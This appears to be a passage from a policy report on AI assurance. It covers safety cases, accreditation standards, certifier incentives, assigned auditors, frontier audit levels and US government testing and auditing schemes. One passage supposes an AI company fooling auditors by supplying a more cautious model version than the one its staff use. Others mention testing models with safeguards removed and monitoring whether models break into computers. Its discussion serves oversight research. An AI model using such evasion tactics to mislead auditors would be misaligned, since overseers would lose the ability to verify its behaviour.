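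The hardest criticism to answer is that AI systems change faster than anyone can review the arguments about them. If the X-ray reader's developer ships an update every month, a three-month review will always describe an old version. The DeepMind reviewers also found no stated validity period for that safety case, even though the company was developing many of the capabilities that could undermine it. They want such a case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The hospital equivalent is a list of triggers like the one above, so that people at least know when to stop relying on an outdated argument.

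Software can help keep a safety case up to date. Lee and colleagues propose a shared set of tools. One builds the safety case and updates it after each round of tests, another helps government bodies or accredited third parties check it, and a registry stores the approved versions. A registry like this would also help a certifier find every hospital affected by a broken guarantee. But Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent even when nobody behind them understands the system, and that the pressure to decide faster leaves less time for scrutiny. They also point out that an attack on the assurance tools could itself lead to harm.

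They propose requiring decision-makers to show that they understand the safety case by explaining it, reasoning from it, predicting what would happen in new circumstances, challenging it and revising it. They devised tests for an invented robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but haven't yet given them to anyone. An assessor at hospital B could more simply ask the night manager what would catch the X-ray reader's mistakes if the archive feed failed at 2 a.m. A manager who answers "the automatic monitor" doesn't understand the safety case they signed.

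## Who tests and certifies, who supervises them and who pays

In most schemes, the company or hospital under assessment chooses and pays the assessor. Certifiers of electrical goods have worked this way for over a century, and their certificates are believable largely because other organisations check the certifiers.

### From test laboratory to international recognition

Suppose the X-ray reader's developer wants a certificate that hospitals in several countries will accept, and hospital B wants one for how it runs the software. Each organisation they deal with has to follow its own international standard:

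| Organisation | Standard | What it must show | Its job in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Competent staff, validated methods and a known margin of error | Runs the reader on 4,000 films |
| Product certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 | Impartial decisions by people who didn't do the evaluation | Decides whether the results meet the product standard |
| Management-system certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | Impartial audits by people who understand AI | Audits hospital B against ISO/IEC 42001 |
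| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Competence to judge the other three, and no business of its own in testing or certifying | Watches the laboratory's staff at work |

Accreditation bodies also inspect each other. Assessors from several countries visit a body, and if it passes, the other bodies agree to treat its accreditations as equal to their own. ILAC ran these agreements for laboratories and IAF ran them for certifiers until the two combined in 2026 as the Global Accreditation Cooperation. A certifier in Lyon can therefore accept a report from a laboratory in Leeds without repeating the tests.

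But regulators don't have to accept it. A British certifier can't approve products under the EU's AI Act unless the EU has an agreement with Britain that allows it. Countries also organise accreditation differently. EU law allows only one accreditation body per country and forbids these bodies from competing with each other. The US has several, so a laboratory that dislikes one body's findings can apply to another.

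### What is still missing for AI

A laboratory's accreditation covers particular methods of measurement. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory must be able to trace each measurement through a series of calibrations to a common reference. Thermometer readings can be traced to the definition of the kelvin, but there is no equivalent reference for identifying a collapsed lung.

Suppose the X-ray reader catches 95% of large collapsed lungs and 50% of very small ones, and a fifth of all cases are very small. One laboratory leaves out the very small cases because they often heal without treatment, and it reports a sensitivity of 95%. Another counts every case and reports

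0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

The requirement is 90%, so the same software passes in one laboratory and fails in the other. An accreditation body could assess both laboratories and rightly find them competent. Laboratories are supposed to compare results where they can, which would expose the disagreement, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a collapsed lung.

In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, the non-profit Fathom interviews people who assess AI and reports that they constantly face this problem. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, helps each client define what "good" means for its system. This suits the client's circumstances, but nobody can compare the results with another firm's. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, finds agents hardest to assess because they can meet so many different situations. If the audited company has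 no test environment, Brown's auditors may have to examine the components one at a time and then judge whether the whole is "probably safe to use". Accidents such as the 737 MAX crashes show how risky it can be to infer a system's safety from its components.

Clients also struggle to tell competent assessors from incompetent ones, so Brown would build accreditation first. These interviewees sell assurance and would gain from a larger market, but they are fairly believable because they are describing weaknesses in their own product.

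### The PIP breast implants

Accreditation bodies and governments can supervise a certifier and still miss a fraud by its customer. To sell breast implants in the EU, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed a certificate from a *notified body*, a certifier that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body.

TÜV Rheinland visited the implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP was filling many implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. The auditors examined its quality system but did not test implants or check its purchasing records. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time around 300,000 women had received PIP implants.

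Nobody proved that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with PIP to keep its fees, and the certifier considered itself a victim of the fraud. But it had little reason to inspect more closely. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless they had evidence of a problem. An auditor who did these things anyway would have spent more and annoyed a customer who could switch certifiers. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim against the certifier in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

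The EU's newer device rules require a surprise visit at least once every five years. They also require notified bodies to test samples and to reapply for designation under stricter conditions. These requirements contributed to long queues. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates. The EU postponed some deadlines until the end of 2028. Strict supervision of AI certifiers would probably lead to the same problem, since there are already few of them.

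Letting customers choose can cause trouble even when every certifier is honest. Suppose each certifier has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe product by mistake, and a developer can approach three of them and publish only the best result. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of getting a certificate is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

With five certifiers it is 41%. The cheapest precaution is a public register where certifiers record each job when they accept it, so a developer can't hide refusals to certify.

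### Four ways to organise the market

The EU's AI Act keeps the notified-body system, in which the developer chooses and pays the notified body. A notified body can't have helped design the product or advised the developer on it, and it must carry liability insurance. It can examine the developer's training and test data and, as a last resort, demand access to the model. National authorities designate notified bodies, monitor them and can withdraw the designation.

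The developer does not choose the assessor when police, immigration or asylum authorities want to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment. A public supervisory authority assesses it instead. In practice, notified bodies will mainly assess biometric systems and AI in products that already needed a notified body, such as the X-ray reader.

Britain is starting with the people who do AI assurance. Third-party firms were still a small part of the assurance market in 2025, when ministers published a roadmap. They promised £11 million for new assurance tools and a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. The code and framework could lead to a professional certificate for individual assessors. The government expected the market's gross value added, a measure of its contribution to the economy, to grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to over £18.8 billion by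 2035 if barriers to using AI came down. But a market can also grow quickly by selling weak certificates. Keir Starmer's government, which published the roadmap, ended in 2026, so its plans may change.

In a third design, which Fathom campaigns for, governments would license private *independent verification organisations*. The government would decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve, such as keeping some type of harm below an acceptable level. The verifiers would work out how to test for those outcomes and compete for customers. Companies that passed would get some protection in lawsuits. Supporters expect competing private experts to update their tests faster than a legislature could. A bill along these lines, SB 813, stalled in the California legislature in 2025.

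Verifiers might compete by being lenient. Legal protection would make this worse, because injured people would find it harder to sue a company that had bought a weak verification. The design therefore depends on whether the government would revoke a verifier's licence, even if several large companies relied on that verifier.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes that developers no longer choose their own auditors. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditors against minimum standards, collects fees from AI companies that opt in, and assigns an auditor to each job. The fees would also support new audit firms, which otherwise have trouble competing with established ones.

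| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who can remove a bad assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified bodies | Usually the developer | Developer | The national authority that designated it |
| UK roadmap | The customer | The customer | Possibly a future professional body |
| Licensed verifiers | Developer | Developer | The government that issued the licence |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in, through pooled fees | The clearinghouse |

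The clearinghouse's weak point is that membership is voluntary. A developer can stay out if it expects a bad report or leave if it receives one. Congress could make membership a condition of selling AI to the federal government, which would give large developers a strong reason to stay.

### Evidence from factory chimneys

Assigning auditors is better supported by evidence than most remedies. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were above it.

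In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, researchers changed the auditing rules for a random half. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a common pool. Other inspectors remeasured some of the emissions, and in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

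This is strong evidence that the whole package worked, but we can't tell from it how much random assignment contributed, because the factories also got the pooled fees and the second measurements. Chimney smoke is also easier to remeasure than an AI company's safety controls. A clearinghouse that assigned auditors but never repeated their work would omit what may have been the most important part of the package.

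Hospital schemes could copy most of this. Hospital B could still choose which scheme to join, but the scheme would pick the inspector, charge a fixed fee and send a second inspector to a few randomly chosen hospitals.

### How much an auditor gets to see

An independent auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company controls the evidence, as PIP did. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. The levels show how much an auditor had to rely on the company's word.

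At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the highest level reached in current practice and recommend it as a baseline. At level 2, auditors need more confidential information and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. Auditors at level 3 make still fewer assumptions, and at level 4 they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

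PIP shows that a company that substitutes a cheaper ingredient can pass any audit that starts from its own paperwork. The equivalent for an AI company might be to give auditors a more cautious version of the model than the one its staff use, which an auditor couldn't detect without comparing the two model files.

Depending on the level, auditors might need to examine the model's internal workings, training records, use of computing power and minutes of safety decisions. They would also interview staff. Companies worry about leaks, so a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI summarise material too sensitive to share directly. This seems riskier, because the auditor would have to trust the summariser.

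They want findings to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards that the government approves, could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. They base this proposal on the US board that has overseen the auditors of listed companies since the Enron scandal.

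The paper has more than forty authors, some of whom work for organisations that sell testing or insurance. It is a plan by well-informed people and has no results yet. The levels would be useful to hospital B mainly as a label. If it bought a chatbot with a level 1 audit, it would know that nobody outside the company had checked most of the company's claims.

### American testing agreements and the secret framework

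The US government does some of the testing itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, has had research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. These let government staff test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers need such versions to find out what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

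On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces in full. It has four main provisions on testing:

- Agencies must build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber attacks and defence.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
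- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- Nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the tests or a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a coalition asked the president to publish it. That month, after a lawsuit, the government reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project about releasing documents. The government later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's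 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

It makes sense to keep test questions secret, not least because attackers might learn from published ones. But that doesn't justify hiding the rules about who takes part, how long testing lasts or what happens after a bad result.

Another weakness of the published order is that the NSA helps set the threshold and its director decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside this arrangement can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first and that government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for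 money.

They do depend on the government, which can also be a problem. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The concern is that a president who wants American companies to move quickly might press testers to approve a model, or to find fault with a company that has fallen out of favour. The Federation of American Scientists had already warned that recent Supreme Court decisions would weaken the independence of federal agencies. The clearinghouse it proposed would be under federal oversight, so Congress would have to protect it from the same pressure.

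### The accord and its auditors

The White House also persuaded six companies to hire outside auditors. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page document. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. Companies that train and deploy the most capable models should have four layers of protection:

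1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it breaks into other computers.
2. An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives reports from everyone above.

This is a sensible structure, and banks have used something similar for years. But the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

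It also doesn't define who can be an auditor or what independence means, as Avani Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or agree to a scope so narrow that the auditor never examines the biggest risks. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real. Two signatories could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and outsiders might not be able to tell.

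By early December, the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). If they keep to that order, they will choose their auditors before settling the standards the auditors are supposed to apply. An auditor hired in December might influence those standards, and could improve them, but it would then be checking compliance with rules it had helped its client write.

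Neither the framework nor the accord would help hospital B much. The government's results on cyber capabilities are classified, the auditors will examine the companies that build general-purpose models, and no one in either scheme will check what happens when the archive feed fails overnight.

### Accountants, insurers and the cost of a wrong certificate

In October, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that works on standards and insurance for AI agents, launched a private scheme that comes closer to what a deployer buys. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports their claim that the scheme is the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

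The scheme combines a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants check a service company's controls over areas such as security and privacy, with certification to AIUC-1, a standard that involves quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly testing suits software that changes often, though a supplier that updates its model monthly could still go through two versions between tests. Accountants must follow strict independence rules, such as a ban on auditing a company in which they have a financial stake, but the company seeking the certificate still chooses the accountant and pays the fee.

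Insurance might counteract that incentive. An insurer that has to pay when a certified agent causes a loss has a reason to keep the standard strict.

The same reasoning applies to making certifiers liable for their mistakes. Suppose a certifier expects £200,000 in future fees from a developer and would lose them by refusing a certificate. If there is a 2% chance that a wrong certificate leads to harm for which a court holds the certifier responsible, the damages would have to exceed

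£200,000 / 0.02 = £10 million

before leniency cost more than it earned. A small firm with £1 million in assets couldn't pay that, so the threat wouldn't have its full effect. Compulsory insurance would put the money there. If the insurer can recognise a lenient certifier, it will charge about £200,000 more to cover the extra risk, and leniency stops being profitable straight away. If it can't, careful and careless firms will pay the same premium and the incentive disappears. Insurers need claims and incident data to tell firms apart, and the incident records for AI are still poor.

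Too much liability can also keep good firms out. Fathom reports that nobody has settled whether the evaluator, the deployer or the developer is responsible when a system passes an independent evaluation and later causes harm. Brown wants specialised insurance for auditors, and Chowdhury wants legal protection for independent evaluators. A reasonable compromise would protect an evaluator who followed a published method and reported its limits, but not one who approved a system without examining it. Insurance works best for losses frequent enough to price. Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks altogether, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to answer those requests quickly.

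Professional qualifications help hospital B find somebody who understands both models and audits, which few people currently do, and a professional body can expel a member who behaves badly. But a qualified person can have the same conflict of interest as anyone else. Enron's auditors were certified accountants, and in 2000 their firm earned about $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from other work for it.

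Of these remedies, assigned auditors with random rechecks have the best evidence. Liability and insurance could support them, especially for ordinary deployed products such as the X-ray reader. Qualifications are worth having in any design. Public assessors make the most sense when the test itself is secret or dangerous.

### Who pays for what everybody uses

All of these assessors need shared facilities, such as test sets and incident registries, but no single customer has enough reason to pay for them. For example, the set of 69,500 labelled chest films would cost nearly £700,000. If 100 hospitals each saved £20,000 by using it, the total benefit would be £2 million, well above the cost, but no hospital would pay £700,000 to save £20,000. Split equally, the cost would be £7,000 per hospital, but each hospital would save more by waiting for the other 99 to pay.

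There are several ways round this, and existing schemes use most of them:

- **Subscriptions.** Members of the Assess-AI registry pay according to their size. This keeps out free riders, but it may also keep out small hospitals, whose unusual machines and patients would make the data more useful to everyone.
- **Taxes.** The EU and its member states put more than €220 million into the Testing and Experimentation Facilities. Public money lets anyone benefit, though a later government can cut it.
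- **A levy.** Companies with shares on American stock exchanges must help to fund the board that oversees their auditors, in proportion to their market value. They can't withhold the money because they dislike a finding.

A levy seems the best way to fund a test set that developers would rather avoid. If hospitals spent £35 million a year on chest-imaging software, a 2% levy on sales would raise £700,000, enough to replace the whole set every year. Developers would probably pass much of the cost on to hospitals, but each hospital would then contribute in proportion to its use of the software.

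Incident reporting systems also need an operator separate from their funder, because people may not confide in whoever pays for the system. The FAA funds the aviation reporting scheme that NASA runs. Developers could fund an AI reporting office in the same way, provided they had no say in what it published.

### Whether large companies gain

An audit costs about the same whether a product has ten customers or ten thousand. If certification costs £100,000, that is 10% of revenue for a company with sales of £1 million and 0.01% for one with sales of £1 billion. The larger company may welcome a certification requirement because it deters new competitors.

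Something similar happened when the General Data Protection Regulation, the European privacy law, took effect in 2018. Websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15%, according to the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg. Small suppliers lost the most, the market became about 17% more concentrated, and Google gained share. The effect faded over the following months, and a privacy law differs from a certificate, so this only suggests that customers may drop small suppliers merely because large ones look safer.

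Desai warns that if assessments are too expensive for smaller firms, the market will have gaps. The AI Act requires notified bodies to reduce their fees for small developers, but this doesn't reduce the staff time, which small firms in the MHRA's Airlock complained about. Exempting small developers would go too far, since a missed collapsed lung is just as dangerous when the software comes from a six-person company. Shared test sets are a better answer, because they lower the cost of producing evidence without lowering the standard. Cost is less of a problem for the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, because they apply only to developers near the frontier, most of which are rich.

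Keeping a review framework secret favours large companies, whatever an audit costs. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that only large companies have read the White House framework, and that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. A small developer can't prepare for tests it knows nothing about, or tell customers how its model would compare with one that a large competitor has already shown to the government. The White House could remove this advantage by publishing the rules and keeping only the test questions secret.
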